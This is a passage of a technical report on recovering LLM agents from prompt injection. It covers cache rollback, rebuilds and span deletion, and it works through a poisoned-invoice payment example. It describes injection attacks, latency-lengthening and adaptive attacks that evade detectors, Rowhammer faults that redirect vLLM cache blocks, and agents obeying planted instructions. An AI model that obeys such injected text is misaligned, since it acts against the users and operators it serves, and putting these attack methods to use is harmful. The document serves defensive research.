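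The finding most relevant to rollback is that ordinary text can cause the wrong answer. A short plain instruction placed before the chunk did so in 17.5% of cases and a longer passage of misinformation in 23.5%, while random text never did. So a normal prompt injection might alter entries in this type of cache by accident. Suppose the malicious invoice came just before the company's payment guidelines in the first conversation. The company rolls back, drops the invoice and loads the guidelines again. A prefix cache would recompute the entries for the guidelines, but a chunk cache might return the ones computed after the invoice. Nobody has tested this in a rollback, and the success rates suggest that it would usually have no effect, but the deleted invoice could still influence the model even though the transcript is clean.

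### Faults in the cache's address table and contents

Each request on a vLLM server has a row in the block table, which lists the memory blocks that hold its cache entries. If one number in the row changes, the model reads a block from someone else's conversation. Wang and colleagues showed that a hardware fault can cause this. They used Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory by accessing neighbouring memory very rapidly. The attacker needs ordinary access to the service, a program running on the same physical machine, and vulnerable memory in that machine.

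The researchers first changed the table directly in software. In 248 medical scenarios, they redirected a patient's request to another user's description of milder symptoms. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of replies recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the patient's question, depending on the model tested and which language model judged the replies.

In physical tests with a 90-minute limit, the fault altered another user's response in 8 of 10 attempts and exposed another user's text in 3 of 10. The conditions favoured the attack, because a special kernel module put the table in vulnerable memory and the researchers paused the serving engine during each burst of memory accesses. vLLM's developers have since confirmed the vulnerability and proposed a patch that compares every entry with a separate record before using it.

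A fault can also alter the stored vectors. vLLM never writes to a block again once it is full, but Yamamoto and Matsuura point out that this is only a software convention. Nothing in the hardware or operating system prevents a change to a full block, and many requests may share it.

In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025), Hossain, Saha and colleagues assumed an attacker who can write to the cache while the model is running, for example through a compromised server program. They added noise to the stored keys, erased them or rotated them. The score on a question-answering test fell from 77.4 to 7.2. The models, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, were small and old by current standards. Someone with that much access to a server could probably do simpler and worse things, including changing the prompt or the reply.

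### Which of these a rebuild would cure

A rebuild can mean two things on a server with a shared cache. The company can resend its clean transcript and let the server reuse whatever matches, or it can make the server compute every token again. For a retained handle, either is enough. For the other causes the difference matters:

| Cause of the wrong state | Resend, with reuse allowed | Compute every token again |
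|---|---|---|
| Retained handle | Cures it | Cures it |
| Damaged block in a shared prefix cache, from a bug or a memory fault | May pick up the same block | Cures this conversation, but the block stays in the cache for others |
| Chunk stored in another context | May pick up the same chunk | Cures this conversation, but the chunk stays in the cache for others |
| Changed entry in the block table | Probably cures it, as a new request gets a new row | Probably cures it, for the same reason |
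| Attacker who can write to the cache | Doesn't stop a new change | Doesn't stop a new change |

Only the first row rests on a direct test of a rollback; the others are inferred from the mechanisms. Hossain and colleagues included a periodic cache reset among their defences, but the attack in that test had not reduced accuracy, so there was no loss for the reset to repair.

An operator can force a full computation by turning off prefix and chunk caching, using a new salt or restarting the server. None of these fixes the bug, so the same conditions could damage the next conversation. The lasting remedies are to patch the software, give each customer who can't trust the others a separate server, and not reuse chunks across those customers.

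Before clearing anything, it is worth finding out whether the text or the state was at fault. Zhao and colleagues use a test that an operator could adapt. The operator keeps the exact transcript from which the application made the flagged request, runs it again with no reuse, always taking the most probable token, and finds the first position at which the new reply differs from the old. Let $y$ be the old token there and $y'$ the new one. The test looks at the gap between their probabilities in the new run:

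$$\Delta = \log p(y') - \log p(y).$$

A small gap means the two tokens were nearly tied, so rounding could have changed which one was chosen. If the new run gives A 52% and B 47%, $\Delta$ is about 0.1, and the original choice of B needs no further explanation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a user's report of such a harmless difference, in which vLLM gave one output when it first computed a prompt and another when it reused the cache. But if the new run gives A 99.9% and B 0.01%, $\Delta$ is about 9.2, and the original run must have used a different state.

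If the new run also chooses B, the cause is probably in the transcript, and the company has to decide how much of it to remove. The test works only if the original reply also used the most probable token at each step, since a sampled reply can differ by chance.

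## Choosing how far back to go

If the cause is in the transcript, the operator has to work out when it arrived. Injected text enters the conversation, later affects a response, and later still sets off an alarm. The rollback has to go back to before the text entered, but the operator usually sees only the alarm.

### Three moments in one conversation

In this longer version of the payment example, the policy naming payee A comes before turn 1. A turn is one input, such as a user message or a fetched document, and the model's response to it.

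| Turn | Input | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the model to settle a supplier's account | Lists the steps |
| 2 | Purchase order, fetched | Confirms the quantities |
| 3 | Delivery note, fetched | Confirms that the goods arrived |
| 4 | Invoice document, fetched, with a line naming payee B | Reports the amount due |
| 5 | The user asks for the tax code | Gives it |
| 6 | The user asks for a summary | Includes "The supplier has moved to a new account, shown on its latest invoice" |
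| 7 | The user sets the payment for Friday | Confirms the date |
| 8 | The user asks for a draft payment record | Drafts it, to be paid to "the new account" |
| 9 | The user says to go ahead | Proposes to pay B, and the check flags it |
| 10 | The payment itself | Never happens |

The injected text enters at turn 4, influences a response at turn 6 and triggers an alarm at turn 9. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) defines attack latency as the gap between the injection and the agent's first departure from its normal task. The latency here is two turns if the summary at turn 6 counts as a departure, and five if only the proposal at turn 9 does.

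Attackers have a reason to lengthen this gap. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents come across planted instructions. In the new versions, the agent made several ordinary tool calls before the harmful one. The attacker's goal, the position of the planted text and the target tool stayed the same, but the success rate rose against all three defences tested: from 6% to 21%, from 8% to 54% and from 15% to 33%.

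The moment when an agent decides to follow injected text is hard to pin down. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. In the banking runs where Qwen3-8B obeyed the text without writing out any reasoning first, only 29% had it act in the same step as it read the text. With reasoning turned on, the decision formed gradually. The first half of the reasoning settled about 55% of the uncertainty about the decision that remained after the model read the text.

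The operator doesn't need the middle moment to choose a restore point, because from turn 4 onwards the model computes every new cache entry with the document in its context, whether or not the responses show its influence. It does matter for anything people have already taken out of the conversation. If someone filed the summary from turn 6, they need to correct it.

### What survives each cut

| Turns dropped | Turns to redo | What remains of the attack |
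|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | The document, the summary and the draft record |
| 5 to 9 | 5 | The document and the first response to it |
| 4 to 9 | 6 | Nothing from this document |

Dropping turn 9 leaves the most material in the history, including the summary. The summary is easy to overlook because it doesn't name B, but even without the document, it would send the model back to the latest invoice.

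Dropping turns 5 to 9 removes the summary, but the model then continues from the document that led to it. In a closely matching experiment, Jia and colleagues replayed AgentDojo episodes exactly up to the step at which the agent read the injected text, then ran the rest several times. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, reruns of banking episodes obeyed the injected text 97% of the time on average if the original run had obeyed it, and 6% of the time if the original had resisted. Rerunning a model like this from the same point will therefore nearly always repeat the first outcome.

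Reasoning made the reruns less predictable. With reasoning, 28% of starting points produced some reruns that obeyed and some that didn't, up from 7% without it. A clean second attempt is therefore weak evidence that the document is harmless, because the next attempt from the same point could obey.

Only the third cut removes the document and everything the model wrote after reading it. It also discards the tax code and the Friday date, which were probably fine, but the user can supply the date again. Deleting turn 4 while keeping turns 5 and 7 is a different operation and has its own problems.

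### Restore points before untrusted reads

At turn 4 the application can't detect that the document is malicious, but it can identify it as external. It can set a restore point before every read from an outside source (here, before turns 2, 3 and 4) and label each restore point with the source about to be read. With an ordinary append-only cache, it only has to save the message list and the cache's length.

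Restore points at regular intervals work less well. If the company saves one before turn 1 and another before turn 6, the second already contains the document, so the company has to restart from the beginning. Fetching several documents in one turn causes a similar problem, because the operator can't separate them afterwards using a saved message list. Fetching them one at a time is slightly slower but gives the operator a restore point between them.

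The company also has to keep restore points, and any record of suspicious sources, for longer than the longest delay it expects. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that compares a risky action with suspicious ones it recorded during a fixed number of preceding steps. If that number were three, an alarm at turn 9 could not be traced to a record made at turn 4.

Checking more often can shorten the delay. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) studies review of each message or tool call just before it takes effect. This review would catch the proposal at turn 9 but might well approve the summary at turn 6, which does no harm by itself.

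### Comparing the costs

Going further back wastes more work if the alarm is false, and stopping too soon leaves the attack in place if it is real. The expected cost of a cut is roughly

$$wn + q\,r\,h\,L,$$

where $n$ is the number of turns to redo and $w$ the cost of each. The second term is the risk: $q$ is the probability that the alarm is real, $r$ the share of real cases in which the injected text would survive the cut, $h$ the chance that surviving text causes a loss nobody catches, and $L$ the size of that loss.

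Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that each turn costs $10 to redo and that surviving text causes an uncaught loss 5% of the time. Suppose also that when an alarm is real, the text came in at turn 4 in 80% of cases, at turn 3 in 15% and at turn 2 in 5%.

| Turns dropped | $r$ | $q$ = 20%, loss of $10,000 | $q$ = 5%, loss of $10,000 | $q$ = 20%, loss of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
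| 9 | 1 | $110 | **$35** | $1,010 |
| 5 to 9 | 1 | $150 | $75 | $1,050 |
| 4 to 9 | 0.2 | $80 | $65 | $260 |
| 3 to 9 | 0.05 | **$75** | $71 | $120 |
| 2 to 9 | 0 | $80 | $80 | **$80** |

When the potential loss is $10,000, dropping turns 4 to 9 is worth it over dropping turn 9 alone if more than one alarm in eight is real. If most alarms are false and the potential loss is modest, the cheapest choice is to redo the last turn and accept the risk. For a large payment, the company should roll back to a point before the model received any untrusted input.

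Dropping turns 5 to 9 is never the best option in the table, because it redoes four more turns and still leaves the document in place. The table assumes that $h$ is the same for every cut. Removing the summary may lower $h$ somewhat, but Jia and colleagues' reruns suggest that it makes little difference with some models.

Finding out more before cutting anything is often better. Suppose a call to the supplier costs $15 and settles whether the alarm is real. The company then redoes turn 9 for $10 if the alarm is false, or goes back to before turn 2 for $80 if it is real. The expected cost in the first scenario is $15 + 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $80 = $39, about half that of the best cut made without calling. The company has to call a telephone number that didn't come from the invoice.

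### Finding the responsible text

If the company knew where the text came in, it wouldn't have to guess how far back to go. In the payment example, it can search the transcript for B's account number, which first appears at turn 4. Such a search gives good evidence when the flagged action contains a distinctive value, but it doesn't help when the action is a yes or no, such as approving a refund. An ordinary log doesn't help either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that a log may record that an agent retrieved a web page and later sent an email without showing whether the page influenced the email.

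Judging from the transcript alone is also unreliable, even when a language model does it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites the Who&When benchmark, on which the best method identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. The paper proposes changing a suspected step and running the agent again to see whether the outcome changes. The company could disconnect the payment tool and rerun the conversation without the invoice document. If the model no longer proposes paying B, the document probably caused the proposal.

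One rerun may not be enough. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Jia and colleagues calculate that it takes 3 to 11 runs for the majority result to be right 90% of the time, on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The test can also miss a document that caused the problem. If the invoice and the delivery note both name B, removing only one of them may not change the result.

Some tools look for the text directly. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, start with a document that a detector has already flagged and work in three steps:

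1. They split the document into short segments wherever the meaning shifts.
2. They use a detector to find the shortest opening stretch that it flags, and mark the last segment of that stretch as injected. They set this segment aside and repeat the search until the detector no longer flags what is left.
3. They look for data that belongs to the injected instruction, by testing whether a segment makes the text after it less probable.

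On AgentDojo, the overlap between the text PromptLocate found and the real injected text ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across groups of tasks, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the text it found cut the attack's success rate from 65% to zero in the banking tasks and from 92% to 5% in Slack, a messaging program. Finding the text takes about 11 seconds per document on a modest graphics card. On another benchmark, general methods for attributing a model's output to parts of its input did much worse, with overlaps of 0.21 to 0.78 against at least 0.94 for PromptLocate.

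Searching over groups of segments makes detection much more accurate. In a test with ten product reviews at a time, three of which carried parts of an injected prompt, a standard detector that checked each review separately missed 69% of the contaminated reviews and flagged 60% of the clean ones. The full method missed 2% and wrongly flagged 1%. An operator who scans each turn separately could have the same problem as the standard detector, because a turn may look harmless without the ones before it.

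These results don't carry over to web pages, where Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *WebSentinel* that PromptLocate's average overlap fell to 0.17. One reason is that the detector they paired it with, DataSentinel, flagged at least 95% of the clean pages in four of five groups. Their own tool, WebSentinel, picks out elements such as pop-ups, forms and comments and asks a language model whether each fits the rest of the page. It missed at most 1.2% of the contaminated pages in any group and flagged at most 1.4% of the clean ones. Even so, if one page in a thousand is malicious, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for each real attack, so it makes sense to run such a tool after something else has gone wrong.

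*RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the search with the response by adding a small set of extra weights to the top of an ordinary model. With these weights on, the model writes an analysis that lists the suspicious sentences and explains what is wrong with them. The weights are then turned off, and the original model responds with the analysis in its context. On AgentDojo, the version built on Llama-3-8B scored overlaps of 0.88 to 0.97, slightly better than PromptLocate. In a separate test of instruction following, it cut the attacks' success rate from 58–73% to at most 4%.

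RedVisor doesn't roll anything back, however. It is fast because it reuses the cache from its analysis, so the model can still attend to the injected text when it responds. The analysis is the useful part for a rollback, because it can show the operator the first turn to remove.

A rollback also needs less precision than these scores measure. *TracLLM* (2025) traces an output to passages of 100 words, and *AttnTrace* (2025) does something similar with the model's attention weights. Either would be precise enough, because the operator only needs to find the first contaminated turn. The trace can miss a few words of the attack without harm, but if it misses an earlier passage, the restore point could be too late.

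The line in the invoice may be the hardest kind to find, because most of these tools look for instructions and the line only makes a false claim. DataSentinel, for example, tests whether a text distracts a model from a simple task, and a false claim about a payee need not do that. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) concludes that current defences largely fail to detect such claims. But the claims don't always mislead a model. The paper also cites a study by Thornton in which comments falsely claiming that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

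### Attackers who adapt

All three tools held up fairly well against attacks their own developers designed to beat them. PromptLocate's overlap stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 across eight such attacks, which included scattering the text through the document and reversing the order of the instruction and its data. RedVisor's overlap fell from 0.94 to 0.82 on Llama-3-8B, but the attack's success rate rose only from 3% to 5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that text altered enough to evade the analysis is often too garbled to influence the model. WebSentinel's miss rate rose from 0.7% to 2% against an automated attacker that had 20 attempts to improve its text.

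Outside attackers may do better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past every detector it tested, including DataSentinel, on which PromptLocate builds. The tests of PromptLocate also assume that a detector has already flagged the document. The payments company's alarm comes from a check on the payee, so an attacker can't prevent it by disguising the text. But PromptLocate still uses a detector to search, so it could find nothing.

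An operator can therefore use these tools to move a restore point earlier, but should be cautious about using them to move it later. If a tool flags the invoice, it is reasonable to go back to before turn 4. If it doesn't flag the delivery note, that is only weak evidence that turn 3 is safe, and relying on it is riskier when the payment is large.

### What the restored model no longer knows

Rolling back to the end of turn 3 removes everything from turn 4 onwards, including any sign that the document was suspicious. The model still has the task of settling the account, so unless something stops it, it will probably fetch the invoice again and read the same line.

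If the application repeats this automatically, the result is a slower version of the resampling loop. Jia and colleagues' reruns suggest that rereading alone is unlikely to produce a better result.

The company has to record what it learned from the incident somewhere that the rollback doesn't touch. The simplest record is a list of blocked sources in the code that fetches documents. If the list is part of the agent's saved state, restoring that state erases the newest entry, so the list needs separate storage.

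What the list blocks also matters. An attacker can get around a blocked web address by moving the document, and around a blocked content fingerprint by changing one character. Blocking the sender covers more, but it may also cut off a genuine supplier whose email account someone has broken into. The company can also put B's account number on hold in the payment system, which works wherever the number appears next. It can limit the number of automatic restores too, so that a second alarm on the same task goes to a person.

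### Warning the restored model

The transcript needs to explain why the invoice is unavailable, or the model may look for the same information elsewhere. A message such as "Ignore the claim that the supplier should be paid through B" would put B's name and the attacker's claim back into both the transcript and the cache. Zhang and Yang's clean runs never contained the attacker's recipient, so a company that uses such a message can't count on the same protection.

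The quotation may still be harmless, because a model can read an attack together with an accurate account of it without obeying the attack. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues added correct analyses of the injected text to the context, and the attacks' success rate fell to 0% for three models and five kinds of attack. The analyses in their training data quote part of each injected sentence and describe what the attacker wants.

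That test differs from a restored conversation in two ways. The injected text was still present, so the analysis had something to counteract, whereas after a clean rollback the warning would be the only source of the claim. The attacks were also instructions, and they succeeded if the model followed them, so the test didn't measure whether repeating a false claim in a warning makes the model more likely to believe it. Nobody seems to have tested this for a restored model.

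The company can avoid the question by using a message that leaves out the attacker's content: "The invoice document is unavailable. Take the payee from the policy and do not look for it elsewhere." The state will then differ from one in which nothing had happened only by words the company chose. The application should use a fixed message because the model that read the document may repeat the claim if it writes the message itself, as it did in the summary at turn 6.

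## Deleting malicious text while keeping what came after it

In the ten-turn conversation, rolling back to before the invoice discards six turns, most of them easy to redo. A longer job loses more. Suppose the payments agent reads the 500-token invoice early in the morning, spends the next 20,000 tokens reconciling forty other suppliers' accounts, and then proposes to pay B. Rolling back to the first 150 tokens would discard a day's work because of one line. The company would rather delete the invoice and keep everything else.

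The context is again $P \,\Vert\, z \,\Vert\, S$, where $P$ contains the policy and task, $z$ contains the invoice, and $S$ contains all later text. The company wants the state after $P \,\Vert\, S$. Deleting the invoice from the message list takes one line of code, but the model computed every cache entry for $S$ with the invoice in its context.

### Computing the later entries again

The exact method keeps the entries for $P$, discards those for $z$ and $S$, and runs a prefill over the text of $S$ placed directly after $P$. *Contexture* (2026) builds this into a serving system. The agent program still sends its full history with a session identifier, and the server filters out the marked spans before the model processes the prompt. The server then reuses the cache up to the earliest removal and prefills the rest. The system is designed to keep long prompts short, but the same steps would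 remove an invoice. A company using it this way should also delete the invoice from its own history, because a request that bypassed the filter would bring the text back.

The cost depends on how much text follows the deleted span. Each recomputed token attends to all of $P$ and to the recomputed tokens up to and including itself, so $L$ tokens need

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} (|P| + i) = L|P| + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

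attention scores per head and layer. In the original payment example $S$ has 150 tokens, which gives 33,825 scores. With 20,000 tokens it is about 203 million. The second term grows with the square of the length, which is why researchers have looked for something cheaper.

Recomputing $S$ takes little time. Su's 27-billion-parameter model took about a second and a half to prefill 16,384 tokens on a consumer graphics card. A customer of a hosted model sends the shortened history and pays the full input price for $S$, because it no longer matches the provider's cache. After a suspected attack, an exact result is worth a few seconds' wait. The faster methods below make more sense for a service that deletes text constantly or runs on slow hardware.

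### Removing only the document's own entries

A tempting shortcut is to cut the invoice's 500 entries out of the cache and close the gap. The later entries then sit 500 positions too far along, but many models make this easy to correct. They use rotary position embeddings, which record a token's position by rotating its key through an angle proportional to that position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the program can move a key back by $|z|$ places with one more rotation:

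$$R_{-|z|}\, R_i\, k_i = R_{\,i-|z|}\, k_i .$$

The values carry no rotation and stay as they are. The whole operation is fast because the model doesn't process any text.

Correcting the positions of the later keys changes only where they appear to be in the sequence. The vector $k_i$ was computed from a token that had already attended to the invoice, so the deleted span still influences the remaining entries. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) makes the same point about this operation, which it calls Shift. It uses the name Replay for recomputing the whole suffix after a valid prefix.

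Memory-saving systems also drop entries from the middle of a cache, which can make the shortcut look safer than it is. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes Penelope, a system that discards an earlier stretch of the cache and keeps the later entries. Those entries stay valid because the conversation's text has not changed, and Penelope recomputes the missing stretch from that text when the conversation continues. Removing a malicious invoice changes the text, so the later entries are no longer valid. If the company dropped the invoice's entries on such a server but left the invoice in the history, the server would recompute the dropped entries.

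The shortcut can also damage the text the operator wants to keep. In Ramesh's test on a modified Gemma 3 model with eight short records, it took 0.05 seconds, but the average log-probability of the answers that should have survived was 5.0 nats per token lower than after a full rebuild. This made a correct token about 155 times less likely, on a geometric average. Ramesh included the operation only as a diagnostic, on one altered model, so the result doesn't show how much damage the shortcut would do in an ordinary transformer.

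### Conclusions stored in later tokens

Li measured how much of a decision can depend on the later entries. One of his prompts gives a customer's account role, a binding rule, thirty neutral rules and more besides, and then a request for a refund. For a verified administrator, the agent should act on the request. For a suspended user, it must refer the case to a human team. Li processed the prompt with one role, switched to the other, and compared four caches at the moment of decision:

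| Cache | Entries for the role | Entries after the role |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old | Old |
| Field-only | New | Old |
| Full-downstream | New | Recomputed |
| Oracle | Clean prefill of the new prompt | Clean prefill of the new prompt |

On a scale where 1 is a full switch to the oracle's decision, the field-only cache scored close to 0 on Llama-3.1-8B, as reported earlier, 0.005 on Gemma-2-9B, and 0.137 on Mistral-7B. Recomputing everything after the role scored 1.0 on both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

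Li proposes that the model works out the answer during prefill and stores it in the cache entries of later tokens, which he calls notes. Most of these tokens are punctuation or part of the instructions just before the decision. Replacing the entries at the eight later positions with the largest effect raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.79 on three models, while replacing eight random positions never gave a score above 0.035. The difference was smaller on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where eight random positions recovered about half of the decision and the best eight recovered about 95%.

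Li also tested whether the later entries stored a conclusion or only a copied fact. Li kept the account role fixed and changed the role named in the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Transplanting the later entries carried over the whole reversal (0.998 to 1.009), while transplanting the entry for the changed word carried over none of it. The later entries therefore held the result of combining the role with the rule.

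In the experiment closest to a deletion, Li left the role and the rule intact and overwrote the later entries with ones from a prompt that had the opposite answer. The model followed the later entries almost completely, with scores of 0.98 to 1.02. A company that deletes only the invoice's entries would be left with a similar cache, with a clean policy at the start and a conclusion drawn from the invoice later on.

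Li tested replacing one legitimate value with another, not deletions or attacks, and the model had no reason to ignore the first value. If a model dismissed an injected line when it read it, the later entries may hold very little of it. The result is also weaker when the decision only repeats a stated value. In near-verbatim lookups, the field's own entries accounted for 0.25 to 0.63 of the decision. Copying a payee's name from an invoice is a similar task, so removing the invoice's entries might well remove a good part of the effect, though not all.

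On Qwen3-8B, refreshing only the role's entries scored 1.00 when the model reasoned step by step before acting and 0.00 when it did not. Li attributes the difference to the model returning to the role as it reasons and working out the answer again. In one recorded case, this took 926 reasoning tokens, compared with 249 with a clean cache. After a deletion, the model has no new value to find. It might return to the policy and choose A, or return to its own summary of the invoice and choose B. Nobody has measured which is more likely.

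### Repairing part of the suffix

If a few positions hold most of the conclusion, recomputing just those might be enough. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair* describes a repair that starts from the shifted cache, recomputes selected positions in order through every layer, and writes the new entries back. The other positions keep their old entries, so a recomputed token still attends to any unrepaired tokens before it and can pick up the invoice's influence from them again.

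The main difficulty is choosing which positions to recompute. In Li's tests, about four were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter model needed more than 64. He ranked positions by their measured effect on the decision, which requires a clean run for comparison, and an operator with a clean run doesn't need the repair. A rule that needs less computation is to recompute the entries that changed most. On eight tasks with Qwen3-8B, this recomputed 14.5% of the prompt and gave the correct decision a probability of only 0.13. Li calls selective repair unreliable and doesn't recommend it as a default.

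### Adding a correction

He instead recommends leaving every old entry in place and appending a line with the new value, such as a notice that the account role has just changed to suspended. On the same eight tasks, this gave the correct decision a probability of 1.00, matching a full prefill with about an eighth of the computation. Stating only the new value worked as well as explicitly ordering the model to override the old one, but telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and evaluate the case again reduced the probability to 0.81.

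The payments company could do the equivalent by appending "The approved payee is A". This takes little compute and is worth doing, but it leaves the invoice's entries in place, along with anything else the invoice said. Li's old values also included nothing to counter a correction, whereas an attacker can write text that anticipates one. One of the malicious files in the KVEraser study contains a claim that the list of tools after it is out of date and that the file's own policy overrides that list. A correction also covers only the decisions that the operator thinks of. If the invoice changed the payment date as well as the payee, a line about the payee would not fix the date.

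### KVEraser

Li and colleagues (a different Li) try to cancel the deleted text's influence without recomputing the suffix. Their method, KVEraser, replaces the span's entries with a learned block of the same length and reuses the rest of the cache:

$$\hat{C} = [\, C_P \,;\, E_\phi(C_P, z) \,;\, C_S \,].$$

Here $C_P$ and $C_S$ are the old entries for the prefix and the suffix. The eraser, $E_\phi$, is the same language model with extra weights turned on, about 0.6% as many as the model has. It processes the deleted text after $C_P$ and produces new keys and values for those positions. The extra weights are off at all other times.

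The block has two jobs. It must stop later tokens from getting the deleted text directly, and it must also offset what the text left behind in $C_S$. The second is possible because attention adds up contributions from every position, so a suitable contribution from the block can in principle cancel an error in the suffix's. Li and colleagues don't calculate the required values. They train the eraser by example. The unmodified model first writes a continuation $a_1, \dots, a_N$ to a request $u$ from the clean text $P \,\Vert\, S$. Training then adjusts $\phi$ to make that continuation as probable as possible from the edited cache, by minimising

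$$-\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \hat{C}, u, a_{<t}).$$

The first 80,000 examples were Wikipedia articles with irrelevant passages inserted. The next 11,500 or so were closer to real uses, and 4,000 of these had a malicious skill file, which is a set of instructions that an agent imports to learn a task.

The number of attention scores needed to build the block is given by the same formula as before, with $L = |z|$, the length of the deleted text. For the 500-token invoice it is 200,250, about a thousandth of the number needed to recompute 20,000 later tokens. In the original example, only 150 tokens follow the invoice, so KVEraser would need six times as many scores as the exact method. KVEraser can save work only when the suffix is longer than the deleted span.

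#### Tests on long prompts

The first test placed two numbers under the same label in a long text. The method had to erase the first, and the model then had to give only the second. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of context increased KVEraser's total time on Qwen3-8B by 29.6%, while full recomputation's grew 17.6-fold. Both gave the right answer almost every time. The results for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, show how the alternatives did:

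| Method | Correct at 1K tokens | Correct at 32K tokens | Seconds per question at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the whole suffix | 100% | 100% | 6.6 |
| Delete and shift | 0% | 3% | 0.8 |
| Tell the model to ignore the span | 5% | 51% | 0.3 |
| Recompute 15%, just after the span | 22% | 29% | 1.5 |
| Recompute 15%, at the end | 26% | 27% | 2.2 |
| KVEraser | 100% | 100% | 0.3 |

Li and colleagues read through the wrong answers and found that delete-and-shift and the partial repairs often gave the right number together with others that were in neither sentence. The near-zero scores for delete-and-shift therefore don't mean that the erased number kept coming back. The edit had disturbed how the model processed the text. When the model was instead told to ignore a sentence, it increasingly gave both the right number and the one from that sentence as the context grew.

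The times include writing the answer. At the longest context, KVEraser saved about six seconds per question on a single data-centre graphics card.

#### Tests with misleading and malicious text

Two harder tests used Qwen3-8B and data that the eraser had not seen in training. In the first, a long document contained a misleading passage of about 100 tokens, and Li and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right without the passage and wrong with it. In the second, a malicious skill file contained instructions for an agent to choose a particular wrong tool. Some instructions were presented as overriding the normal choice, and others as a notice that the correct tool had moved. Contexts in this test had a median length of about 10,900 tokens.

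| Method | Wrong answers (822 questions) | Wrong tool (100 tasks) | Attacker's tool (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and shift | 329 | 72 | 53 |
| Tell the model to ignore the text | 625 | 38 | 38 |
| Recompute 15%, just after the span | 165 | 58 | 44 |
| Recompute 15%, at the end | 325 | 45 | 36 |
| KVEraser | 94 | 14 | 14 |

KVEraser was the most accurate of the approximate methods on both tests. Full recomputation was more accurate, but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long on the questions and 10.7 times as long on the tool tasks. Each of the two partial repairs beat the other on one test, so it seems an operator can't rely on recomputing any fixed part of the suffix.

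For an operator, the 14 failures matter more than the ranking, because in each one the agent chose the attacker's tool after the eraser had supposedly removed the attacker's text. With 100 tasks, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 22%, and that range is too narrow because the tasks came from only 40 conversations. The eraser was also trained on thousands of malicious skill files, though with a different set of tools, so an unfamiliar kind of attack could succeed more often.

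The misleading passages are more like the invoice, which makes a false claim but gives no orders. KVEraser got 94 of the 822 questions about them wrong, and in about half of those it gave the answer that the deleted passage suggested.

An attacker who knows about the method might also target the eraser, because it has to process the malicious text to build the replacement. Text that made the eraser produce a useless or harmful block would still affect the model after being deleted. The study doesn't report such an attack, and it may be hard to construct.

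Li and colleagues state that the method aims for the same behaviour, not the same cache, because "the reused suffix states still reflect the erased span". It therefore approximates effect-level consistency but does not provide attended-state integrity. They tested one continuous span at a time, in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, and assumed that something else had already found the span. Accuracy fell from 80% with 100-token spans to 78% with 1,000-token spans.

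### Recording which message each entry came from

Ramesh's Gemma 3 study starts from a practical need. A program that is going to delete one exchange from a long conversation has to know which cache entries belong to it. Ramesh labels each entry with its exchange when the model first processes the text. He also adds a gate to the layers that attend to the whole conversation, which gives each older entry $i$ a coefficient $\alpha_i$. If $a_i$ is the model's normal attention weight for that entry, the gated weight is

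$$\tilde{a}_i = m\,\frac{a_i \alpha_i}{\sum_j a_j \alpha_j}, \qquad m = \sum_j a_j .$$

Suppose three entries from the older text each have an attention weight of 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Coefficients of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 divide that total into new weights of 0.3, 0 and 0.3. The middle entry then contributes nothing, and the older text still receives 0.6 of the attention. To delete an exchange, the program excludes its entries and recalculates the coefficients of the others.

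The coefficients must add up to one, and each has an upper limit, so the program can delete only part of a block this way. With Ramesh's settings, it can delete at most 30% of the entries. In a block of ten entries, no coefficient can exceed 1/7. If the program removes two entries, the remaining eight coefficients can still add up to one, but if it removes four, the remaining six add up to at most 6/7, and the program has to rebuild from the text. If the payments company's 800 tokens formed one block, the limit would be 240 tokens, far fewer than the 500 in the invoice.

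The edit worked fairly well, judging by the model's answers. The edited model gave the deleted answer only slightly more often than a model that had never read the exchange. It also kept most of what it should have, correctly answering 44 of 96 questions about other exchanges, compared with 46 after a full rebuild.

In one test conversation about a mortgage, the user first mentions pre-approval for \$350,000 and later updates it to \$400,000. With the update deleted, the edited model correctly gave \$350,000, as did the rebuilt one, while a model told to forget the update still gave \$400,000. Deletion can also fail. In another conversation, a user says that a small screwdriver is missing and later mentions having a spare. Ramesh deleted the later exchange and asked whether the user had a spare. In one of three versions of this conversation, the edited model answered "Yes" and the rebuilt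 model "No". In the other two, both models answered "Yes", so the wrong answer isn't always a trace of the deleted text.

The earlier test for whether memory had once held a record found differences that weren't visible in the answers. Its score is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.517 with all records pooled, but ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 for individual records. Pooling may obscure the differences because a test value that is high for one record is ordinary for another. Detecting that a record once existed is mainly a privacy problem, but it also shows that the remaining entries differ from clean ones in a way that affects the output.

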